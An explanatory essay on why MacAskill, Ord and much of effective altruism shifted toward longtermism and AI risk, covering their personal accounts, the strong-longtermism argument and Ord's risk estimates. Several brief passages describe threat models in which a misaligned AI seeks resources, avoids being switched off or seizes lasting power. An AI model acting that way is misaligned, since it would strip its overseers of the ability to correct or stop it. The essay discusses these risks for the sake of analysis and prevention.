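# MacAskill and Ord on why effective altruism turned to the long-term future

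## What MacAskill and Ord say changed their minds

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and try to act on them. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped start it. In 2009 they set up Giving What We Can, a society for people who pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and at first they concentrated on global health and poverty. Ord now researches AI governance at Oxford, according to *Dr Toby Ord*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. On his website, MacAskill calls his current subject "AGI Preparedness". He is trying to work out what people should do before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.

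Effective altruism allowed for this kind of change from the beginning, because it asks donors to compare causes as well as charities. Most fundraisers take the cause as given. A good cause is not good enough for effective altruists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022). A donor who pays for malaria nets because they save more lives per pound than the local hospital appeal has accepted a principle that could later favour a different cause over malaria nets.

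The long-term future came to compete with poverty as a cause. Longtermism is the view that influencing that future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Most of the practical work concerns existential risks, which Ord (2020) defines in *The Precipice* as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

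There are three explanations for why MacAskill and Ord, and much of EA with them, turned to the long-term future. The reasoning explanation is that EA's members judged the arguments and evidence for working on long-term risks to be good. The funding explanation is that large donors wanted such work and paid for it. The early-agenda explanation is that EA hardly turned at all, since its core cared about existential risk from the start and presented itself to the public as focused on poverty.

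Ordinary descriptions of EA's origins give some support to the last two explanations. MIT Technology Review lists among EA's roots the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, early AI research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the habits of newly rich Silicon Valley donors. On the other hand, the philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic, accepts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that EA originally dealt with global poverty and factory farming, and she treats longtermism as an outgrowth of it. The explanations can also be true together, since a donor persuaded by an argument may pay other people to act on it.

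Neither MacAskill nor Ord seems to have published a work devoted to the reasoning explanation, so readers have to piece it together from a few pages of a book, a forum post and some long interviews. In these sources it is easy to confuse three claims that need quite different evidence: that arguments changed MacAskill's and Ord's own minds, that arguments changed the movement, and that the arguments are sound. The two men can describe how their own views changed, but they can't simply speak for the thousands of people in the movement. Whether the arguments are sound is a philosophical question, and answering it wouldn't settle either historical claim, because people often accept bad arguments and sometimes reject good ones.

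### Ord's account

Ord tells his story in about a page of the introduction to *The Precipice*. He specialised in ethics, and his early work dealt with global health and poverty, on which he advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government. He found that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as for him. *Toby Ord*, a short profile by Giving What We Can, adds that he calculated he could save tens of thousands of years of healthy life by donating part of his future income, and that he already had most of the things he valued on a student stipend. So he made his pledge, and founded Giving What We Can when others asked how they could do the same.

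Ord describes himself as "coming to the topic only reluctantly" when he turned to humanity's long-term future, because there was so much present suffering to deal with and the future was more abstract and less visceral. He writes that he changed his mind as he reflected on the evidence and ideas that ended up in the book. He came to think that the risks to humanity's future are as real and urgent as present suffering, that they are more neglected, and that future people may be even less able to protect themselves from us than the dispossessed of our own time.

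These are close to the reasons a person might give for helping the global poor. Someone is badly off or in danger, few people are helping, and the victims have little power over those who could help. Ord applied the same reasons to a different group, which makes his account somewhat coherent. But the account lacks historical detail, because Ord gives no date for the change and identifies no particular argument or discovery that decided it.

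A September 2017 interview, Wiblin (2017), *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, narrows the dates a little. Ord was already working on the book, and said he had spent "quite a few years" on the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute, then Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He thought the welfare of future people was the strongest moral reason to prevent extinction, but he gave others too. Extinction would cut off future achievements in art and science. It would also break a partnership between generations, an idea he took from Edmund Burke. And if a billion years of civilisation may lie ahead, he thought that gambling with them for the sake of one century was as reckless as risking your whole life for the sake of the present minute. Ord thought that some people who questioned the importance of extinction had considered only the welfare argument. If he is right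 about the other reasons, a reader could reject any one theory of ethics and still share his priority. However, the reasons he gave do not show which of them changed his mind.

### MacAskill's account

MacAskill has told his story at more length, above all in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that he co-founded. In 2009, when MacAskill was a master's student, Ord presented the idea of Giving What We Can to him. MacAskill asked about Ord's biggest worries about the project. Ord replied that one was that global health might be the wrong focus, and that they should perhaps work on existential risks such as catastrophic pandemics and AI. MacAskill thought this was "totally crackpot". He stopped thinking so within three to six months, but took years to agree. He accepted the case intellectually around the time he wrote *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction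 to EA, and decided to shift his own work towards these risks only in 2017.

The idea put MacAskill off in 2009 partly because very few people held it, and many of them were on blogs or at the edges of academia. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the American judge Richard Posner had published a sober book on catastrophic risks years before, and wondered whether duller, cost-benefit language would have persuaded people sooner. MacAskill thought that very possible, but said Posner's reasoning was fundamentally different because Posner discounted future welfare by about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit 300 years away counts for less than 1/300 as much as the same benefit today, so the long-term future has almost no weight.

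MacAskill accepted fairly early that the future is very big in expectation, which means averaging its possible sizes, weighted by their probabilities. (For example, a 10% chance of living another hundred years adds ten years to a person's life expectancy.) He reckons that even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand people are still to come for every person alive today. His main doubts were about the steps from the size of the future to a decision about what to work on.

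The most philosophical of them came from population ethics, the part of ethics that asks whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence. In 2009 MacAskill took existential risk to mean only extinction. But extinction doesn't deprive future people of anything in the usual sense, because they never exist, so their absence is a loss only if failing to create a happy life is a loss. MacAskill now thinks it is. If it would be bad to create a life of pure torment, he asks, why would it not be good to create a wonderful one? But he puts more weight on an argument that avoids this question. People can also make the future better for whoever will exist, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship, and that is worth doing whether or not extra happy lives count. He therefore told 80,000 Hours that population ethics is "essentially irrelevant to the case for longtermism".

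That reply works for longtermism in general but less well for preventing extinction, which the doubt was about. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born still has a long-term reason to fight permanent tyranny, but their reasons to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone are mostly about the people it would kill. Wiblin made a similar point in the interview, saying that the answer might affect where a longtermist focuses, and MacAskill agreed.

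He also listed the question of whether the future will be good on balance, since there is little point in prolonging a bad one. He had always thought it would be, and included the question only because the case could also fail there.

A more practical doubt was whether economic growth or better education might do more for the long term than direct work on extinction. The answer was that growth must level off. Within thousands of years at most, civilisation will be about as well off as technology will ever make it. Faster growth brings that point forward but changes little afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation would reach its ceiling in 5,000 years and then last another million. Growth that brought the ceiling forward by ten years would add ten years at that level. Cutting the chance of an early extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would add about a thousand years,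 in expectation. MacAskill said only that growth is not "directly" a way of influencing the very long term, which leaves open the possibility that a richer or better educated society would handle the dangers better.

MacAskill's longest-held doubt seems to have been about tractability, or whether anybody could do anything. He went to five-hour seminars on superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute and concluded that he would achieve more by building a movement than by being one more participant. He still believes that he was right, given the options at the time. He admits to one large error, which was underestimating the audience for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that came out of those seminars. He would have guessed that it might sell one or two thousand copies, but it sold 200,000.

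By his account, the work had become more concrete. In 2009 he could not have named a project against engineered pandemics that seemed worth funding, but by 2022 he could describe two. One was far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air and surfaces of occupied rooms. Because it works by physical means, it could stop a very wide range of pathogens, including ones that a clever attacker had designed. The other was a programme to screen wastewater around the world for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria, so that outbreaks could be detected much sooner. In AI, the boom in machine learning had given researchers actual models to test for deceptive behaviour. He told 80,000 Hours that the recommended actions had once felt brittle, the kind of thing about which "we could easily be fooling ourselves", but that there was now a list of things to do.

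This is probably the most persuasive part of his account because it is so specific. But he called far-UVC very early stage, so by 2022 he had only a project with a mechanism and a budget, whereas the bed nets that EA donors had paid for had already saved thousands of lives. He also spoke of how much people had learned about pandemics "over the last few years", which in August 2022 largely means the years of Covid-19. Lessons from Covid cannot explain a decision he made in 2017, though they may explain why he was so confident in 2022.

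### The decision of 2017

MacAskill gives several causes for the decision itself. *Doing Good Better* was out, the movement had grown, and he had wrapped up some projects, so he was free to choose. People were also arguing energetically about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had appeared in 2016, and in 2017 a couple of people he respected were arguing for an even chance of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments and was not particularly convinced, and he noted in the interview that the five years had just run out. But the inquiry led him to other questions, which he wanted to work out for himself, and this eventually led to *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism. He said in Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill* (2022) that writing it became his main focus only in the spring of 2020,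 when the pandemic arrived as a "brutal reminder" of such risks.

So he ended up rejecting the arguments that set off his inquiry. This fits the explanation that reasoning changed his mind reasonably well, since someone merely following a fashion for AI would have accepted the short timelines more easily. But much besides argument was involved. He had a gap in his schedule, and friends whose opinions he took seriously were excited about something.

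He also did not accept the strongest version of the view. In 2022 he said he felt very confident that the long-term future should be one of society's priorities, but was less happy to defend in public the claim that it is the most important one. The objection that troubled him most came from intellectual history. New ideas have repeatedly overturned people's views of what matters most. Population ethics became a real field only in the 1980s, and as late as 2010 people worried about existential risk counted nanotechnology among their top causes, though they no longer do. A longtermist of 2022 might be making a similar mistake.

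### Two memories of 2009

Ord says he turned to existential risk "reluctantly", but MacAskill remembers him raising it when they first met in 2009, before they had founded their poverty charity. MacAskill says he thought it was mad at the time. If Ord was already raising the subject then, it is unclear how he could have come to it slowly.

Ord probably took the argument seriously all along but was reluctant to change his work. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalled that in the early days of Giving What We Can, Ord used to argue about whether global health was the right focus with people on LessWrong, an online forum where existential risk was a popular subject. Ord's reply was, in effect, that he was actually doing something. He could have held that position for years while suspecting that his critics might be right about which problem was bigger.

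A defender of the early-agenda explanation can cite the same conversation, because at least one founder had existential risk in mind before the public work on poverty began. But the explanation also requires the poverty work to have been a front. In MacAskill's story, Ord raises existential risk in answer to a direct question, as a reason why their project might be mistaken, which sounds like doubt. However, this recollection is thirteen years old and comes from one of the two people whose sincerity is at issue.

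### From two men to a movement

MacAskill (2025) makes his plainest statement about EA as a whole in an October forum post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He describes EA as taking seriously the question of how to do the most good, and following the arguments and evidence "wherever they lead". He had heard people say that he had switched from EA to AI, but he writes, "I haven't switched my focus away from EA at all." He says the world has changed quickly and he is applying the same principles to it. He compares EA with Y Combinator, a firm that invests in the start-ups it expects to make the most money. It still follows that principle even if, as he estimates, about 90% of the companies it backs now work on AI.

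Part of this is true by definition. If EA is a method, then people who keep using the method haven't left EA, however much they change causes. MacAskill took the same view in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that he had no particular attachment to the words "effective altruism" and that what matters is the mindset of trying to see things accurately and being sensitive to how much is at stake. That is a fair way to use the term, but it doesn't show whether people in the movement changed course because of arguments.

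In the post, MacAskill complains that very few people in EA now try to work out which new causes deserve attention, and that people can use talk of putting principles first as cover for keeping the old causes. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that social movements tend to get stuck on a fixed set of priorities, for structural reasons that he expects to apply to EA too. He is therefore describing an ideal and urging the movement to live up to it. He also says that some employers pay new technical AI safety researchers around a million dollars a year, including equity. When the arguments and the pay both favor the same work, it is hard to tell which of them motivates a given person.

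In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled that jobs in EA organisations used to pay substantially less than the market rate, so people could be sure their colleagues were not there for the money. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund tried to increase its giving very fast, and it became hard to know why new people had joined. Ord's remark supports the view that reasoning led early members to focus on the long-term future, but weakens that view for people who joined late. It does not show what large donors wanted in the years between.

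MacAskill's reasons have also changed since 2022. In the 2025 post, he doubts that much still depends on longtermism. He expects AI to transform society so soon that ordinary concern for future generations would be enough to justify working on it.

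## The argument for strong longtermism

MacAskill's early doubts were about how to get from the size of the future to a decision about what to work on. He later set out the steps with Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They defend one claim about which options are best and another about what people ought to do. They need both because many philosophers deny that people must always do what would be best. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five.

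They call the claim about value axiological strong longtermism. They hold that, in the most important situations where people have to make a decision today, any option close to the best overall (or "near-best") must also be close to the best for the far future, and must do much more good then than in the near future. The claim about duty, deontic strong longtermism, is that in the same situations "one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future" and whose benefits are much larger in the far future than in the near future.

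Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting a surprisingly long time after a decision is made, and they suggest 100 years. They consider decisions by a society or a person with money to spend on any cause, and by a person choosing a career. They judge an option by what people could know when they chose it, so a good choice may still turn out badly. They think the good people can do in the far future is many times larger than the good they can do in the near future, which they do not consider small.

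The 2019 version was bolder in places. In it, Greaves and MacAskill made their claim about "a wide class of decision situations", put the boundary at 100 or even 1,000 years, and wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". In 2021 they dropped the remark about tie-breakers and added the condition about the size of the benefits. Global Priorities Institute (2021), in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, also lists new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism. A forum post, *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*, points out that Greaves and MacAskill had changed their minds about where the argument was weakest. They had worried most in 2019 that effects on the future might fade away, but by 2021 they were more worried about their cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism.

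The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Its main claim was still the same in a 2023 draft, which Greaves and Tarsney quote in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill had already hinted at this in 2021, when they wrote that their case depends on how little the world spends on the far future. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects.

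### From a large future to the best option

Suppose the best near-future option would do 1 unit of good within a century, and another option would do 1,000 units after that century and no harm during it. Any option close to the best overall must then do almost 1,000 units of good, and at most 1 of them can come in the first century. So Greaves and MacAskill only have to show that the best far-future benefits are many times larger than the best near-future ones.

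Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets as their benchmark for near-term benefits. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that some more speculative project might do more good in the near term, and they leave out any effects of the nets on the far future.

For the far future, Greaves and MacAskill start from the expected number of people to come. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, that number is 10^14, or a hundred trillion. They call this their restricted estimate; their low estimate is 10^18 and their main one is 10^24. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Thornley gets 10^14 from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

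The larger estimates of future lives come from space settlement and from digital minds, which could live in more places than humans and use energy more efficiently. By one cited estimate, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could include 10^36 biological lives, so even a 0.01% chance of it adds 10^32 to the expected number of lives. Pessimism makes much less difference, since a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number.

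A big future supports strong longtermism only if people can affect it, and the effects of most acts probably fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which last for a very long time once the world enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, and one is better, changing the odds between them has a lasting effect. Extinction is an obvious persistent state, since humanity would not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, because an AI can copy itself and does not age. The AI might have seized power, or a dictator might have built it to keep his ideology in force after his death.

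Greaves and MacAskill add that a society with no good long-term project today could fund research, or invest the money until a project turned up. So a critic who says that nothing can be done would have to be nearly certain that no good project will ever turn up.

### What $100 buys

In the AI example, they put the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would cut the risk by at least one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so if the effect is proportional, each $100 cuts the risk by at least one in a trillion. Multiplying this by the number of future lives gives the top row of this table. The other rows use their figures for pandemics, asteroids and bed nets.

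| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, AI safety work, pandemic work and the asteroid search are all far more cost-effective than bed nets. On the restricted estimate, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, only AI safety work is more cost-effective, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic work is slightly less cost-effective than bed nets, and the asteroid search is far less so. But the asteroid figures have the best evidence, while Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness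 of AI safety work. A reader who accepts only the restricted estimate must therefore base the case for strong longtermism on AI safety work, the example with the weakest evidence.

In a survey of 352 leading AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5%, so the 0.1% looks cautious. But they cite no survey, model or past case for the 1%, which is their own judgement from a time when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it.

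Their comparison could still hold even if the 1% were far too high. If $1 billion prevented only one AI catastrophe in 400,000, the spending would still match bed nets on the restricted estimate. An error about the direction of the effect would be much more serious, because if the spending made a catastrophe even slightly more likely, the same multiplication would give an enormous expected harm.

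### Population ethics and discounting

MacAskill's early doubt about population ethics is strongest under person-affecting views, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on these views, preventing extinction may not be better than distributing bed nets.

Their reply uses the example of a takeover involving AI. An AI that took over, or a dictator who used AI to enforce his rule, might well want a vast and long-lasting civilisation. The future population would then be large with or without the takeover, so preventing it would improve future lives without adding more of them. The same reply works for readers who expect the future to be bad on balance, because they too have a reason to make it less bad. A few strict person-affecting views would still conflict with the argument, since changing the course of history also changes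 who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible.

This reply works well for the dictatorship but less well for an AI takeover, after which almost everybody might be an AI. The reply then works only if those AIs are conscious and matter morally. If they don't, a takeover that kills all humans amounts to extinction. The restricted estimate gives digital minds no chance, so a reader who uses it can't avoid the problem. Greaves and MacAskill do not divide their 0.1% between takeovers and dictatorships, so a reader persuaded only by the dictatorship case has to supply their own smaller number.

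The argument depends on the assumption that a benefit counts equally whenever it comes, since even a modest discount rate like Posner's would defeat it. They say nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on the subject, 38% agreed with a rate of about zero.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is the worry that we cannot tell whether an act's far-future effects are good or bad on balance. Some cluelessness is harmless. A trip to the shops may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but we have no reason to expect those people to be better or worse than if we had stayed at home, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety work is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to assume the work is at least as likely to backfire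 as to succeed.

They also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force because it had not occurred to them that science mattered. Modern longtermists may be missing something just as important. The reply is that people can act only on the considerations they know about, and can set aside some probability for everything they haven't thought of. This shows that a medieval longtermist could have been rational, but it gives little assurance that longtermist projects will do good.

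Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary, and they give an example in which the argument fails. Suppose there are only 10^14 people to come, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. Some philosophers think that with so little evidence a person should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include numbers this low, though they are less sure of that.

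All of these numbers are positive, however. Readers who discussed the paper under *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update* complained that it does not properly deal with what Greaves herself has called complex cluelessness, where the evidence is messy and points in different directions. Safety research, for instance, might make AI systems more useful and so bring dangerous ones sooner. If someone's honest estimates of an action's effect range from slightly harmful to slightly helpful, a larger future multiplies the harm as much as the help, so it doesn't help them decide. This seems more worrying than the arbitrary size of the numbers, because even the main estimate of 10^24 lives does not resolve it.

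### How long the effects last

Even effects in the right direction may not last. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. Forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, and he knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. In the paper's 2020 version, he describes influence that "fades out", where people might substantially raise the chance that some good state exists in 100 years but barely change the chance that it exists in a million years.

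The value of trying to bring about a lasting good state depends on how much better that state is than the alternative, how much people can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the alternative would have lasted. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that wiped out the difference between the two states, that difference would last 1,000 years on average, even if the Earth stayed habitable for 500 million. Preventing extinction this century is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone in the next few centuries, which is why longtermists care whether we live in a time of perils that will end.

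The AI example can still hold if its effects fade a lot, provided its other assumptions are right. With ten billion lives a century, it matches bed nets as long as the difference it makes covers about 250 years of the far future. The pandemic example falls slightly short of bed nets even if the difference lasts a million years. It beats them only if its effects last into a future with far more people, probably in space.

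Tarsney compares long-term and near-term projects in two models. In one, humanity settles space indefinitely, and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time, as the volume of an expanding sphere does. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing. He defines the far future as starting 1,000 years from now, and where the facts are uncertain, he tends to choose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. But he assumes that people should maximise expected total welfare, so that he can test the problem of prediction separately from the moral objections.

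Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the facts, much of longtermism's advantage in expected value comes from those probabilities. Allowing for uncertainty about which model is right makes the case stronger, but also more open to the charge of fanaticism. He concludes that longtermists may need either empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, or a tolerance for fanaticism.

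### Fanaticism

Fanaticism means basing decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

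One reply is that the alternatives are also bad. Suppose you swap a certain benefit for one that is very slightly less likely but far larger, then make the same kind of swap many more times. Each swap looks sensible, but by the end you have almost no chance of getting anything. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that there are only three ways to deal with such cases. You can accept the long odds, turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

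The other reply is that the odds are not so tiny for a whole society. In the AI example, $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. But at the same rate, a $10,000 donation changes the odds by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals giving at that level. For a $100 donation the figure is one in a trillion, the same odds as in their own example of a fanatical gamble. This matters for effective altruism because it began by asking individuals for donations.

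### From value to duty

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to move from a claim about value to a claim about duty. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and no serious moral rule forbids it. They hold that the most important decisions today meet these conditions. So people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions, and if the claim about value is true, that option will also be near-best for the far future.

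They note that their principle is very similar to one that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in 1972. Writing about famine, Singer argued that people ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything of moral significance. Donors who gave to the global poor for this reason had therefore already accepted much of the moral part of the case for strong longtermism, though they could still reject its claims about the future or its use of small probabilities.

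Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to a great many people cannot add up to a duty, and spending on AI safety improves each future person's prospects only minutely. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also improve each person's prospects only minutely, and that in at least some such cases people clearly have a duty. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this difference may matter when choosing between the near and the far future.

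They also deny that the argument would excuse atrocities. They say that even if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences, using the guillotine broke a serious moral rule, and the French could have reached liberal democracy without it.

### The weaker claim

Fourteen months after the 2021 version, MacAskill defended only the weaker view, longtermism, in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the difference did not yet matter in practice. Society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on protecting future generations, and he would be very happy with 1%, so there was no need to settle whether the right figure was even higher.

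That is a reasonable thing to say to a government, but it helps less with a donor's choice between bed nets and AI safety, because the weaker view doesn't settle which should get the next $100. A forum essay, *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, presents the strong view as more worrying, since it would justify ignoring global poverty except where poverty affects the far future. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his other reason for making only the weaker claim in public was that he was more confident of it.

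## How the two books get from the long-term future to AI

Someone can care about the long-term future and still see no reason to work on AI. They might fund schools or scientific research instead, or save the money for later generations, who will know more. Ord raised this difficulty in an April 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Humanity has been growing richer and more powerful, so we would expect future people to be better than us at looking after themselves, and it is unclear why they would need our help. Ord answered that some losses are permanent, so later generations could not repair one that happened this century.

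*The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) both argue that AI could cause a loss of this kind fairly soon. Ord relies mostly on estimates of risk, while MacAskill writes more about the values that will govern the world if humanity survives.

### Ord's reasons for protecting humanity

In 2020 Ord still cared most about the long-term future and still appealed to Burke's partnership between generations, but for people who were not moved by these, he offered other reasons to avoid an existential catastrophe. He told the Institute that the most obvious is that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time. Humanity may also be the only intelligent life in the universe. And it is behaving imprudently, since it rarely plans more than a couple of elections ahead when it is only about a fifth of the way through the lifespan of a typical species.

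Ord was much less enthusiastic about the argument that even a tiny chance of saving 10^30 future people outweighs everything else. He said he had always found it "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the faulty step but still don't believe the result. He wrote the book partly to persuade people outside EA, so it may give more reasons than he relied on himself. But his remark about the trick is evidence against the idea that enormous numbers alone converted him.

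All these reasons apply to any existential catastrophe, whatever its cause. Ord needs probabilities to get from them to AI.

### The estimates for this century

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
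| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
| Total, including other and unforeseen risks | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Humanity has survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If those risks had carried even a 1% chance of ending humanity in each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion.

AI has no such record. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from the view of AI experts that AI has roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then supposes that, if this happened, humanity would have about a one-in-five chance of losing control of its future, which makes the overall risk about one in ten. He takes the second step seriously because humans control the planet through their mental abilities, and could lose that position to something with greater ones. Nobody knows how to make sure that such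 a system would share our goals. If it had other goals, it would have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

The 1 in 10 is Ord's own degree of belief. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are there "to show the right order of magnitude". They also assume that people will respond to the dangers, and Ord says he would have made them substantially higher otherwise. The ranking could hold despite large errors, since AI would still be well ahead of nuclear war if its true risk were a tenth of his figure. But someone who doubts the one in five has little to check it against, and AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. Ord's 1 in 10 is also a hundred times the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill used.

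In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four largest risks. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had changed very much. Climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme cases less likely. Nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had also withdrawn.

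Some of the changes in AI were reassuring and others were not. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents and had been trained on an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong. Ord concluded that the scenario he had focused on no longer applied directly, and that the difficulty was now to make AI care about ethics, since it already had the information. Governments had also begun to take the risk seriously, but some of the world's largest companies were now racing each other. Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, so it is less reassuring than it was that the models are not inherently agents. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argued for "broad timelines"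 for AI, and he still found an explosion in its abilities credible.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing that risk, though they seem to strengthen it. He extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*.

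Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that every century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At Ord's figure of 1 in 6, this comes to 5*v*, so humanity can expect about five more centuries.

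Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, a total of *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. That would still be an enormous achievement, since a century includes billions of lives, but it is far from astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of future lives assumes about 10,000 more centuries, so anyone who expects a 1-in-6 risk in every century can't use it.

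More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, Thorstad finds that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half a century. If value doesn't grow this way, but a project could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century as well, it would be worth five-ninths of a century.

The time of perils makes a much larger difference. This is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk stays at 1 in 6 for two centuries and then drops to Ord's natural level of 1 in 10,000. On Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 140 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth little more than a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably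 not survive that long.

### Ord's reasons for expecting safety

Ord blames the danger on a gap between humanity's power, which has grown very fast, and its wisdom, which has barely grown. He calls this "unsustainable" and expects humanity either to act decisively within a few centuries or to lose its future. This is a good reason to think the danger can't last long, but it could end in extinction. He also needs a reason to think that survivors would be safe.

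Ord calls lasting safety "existential security", a state in which risk is low and humanity has the means to keep it low. In his 2024 talk, he hoped new norms would come first, then treaties and institutions, with substantial progress over decades. He also hopes humanity as a whole can become more patient, prudent and united, even if individual people don't improve much.

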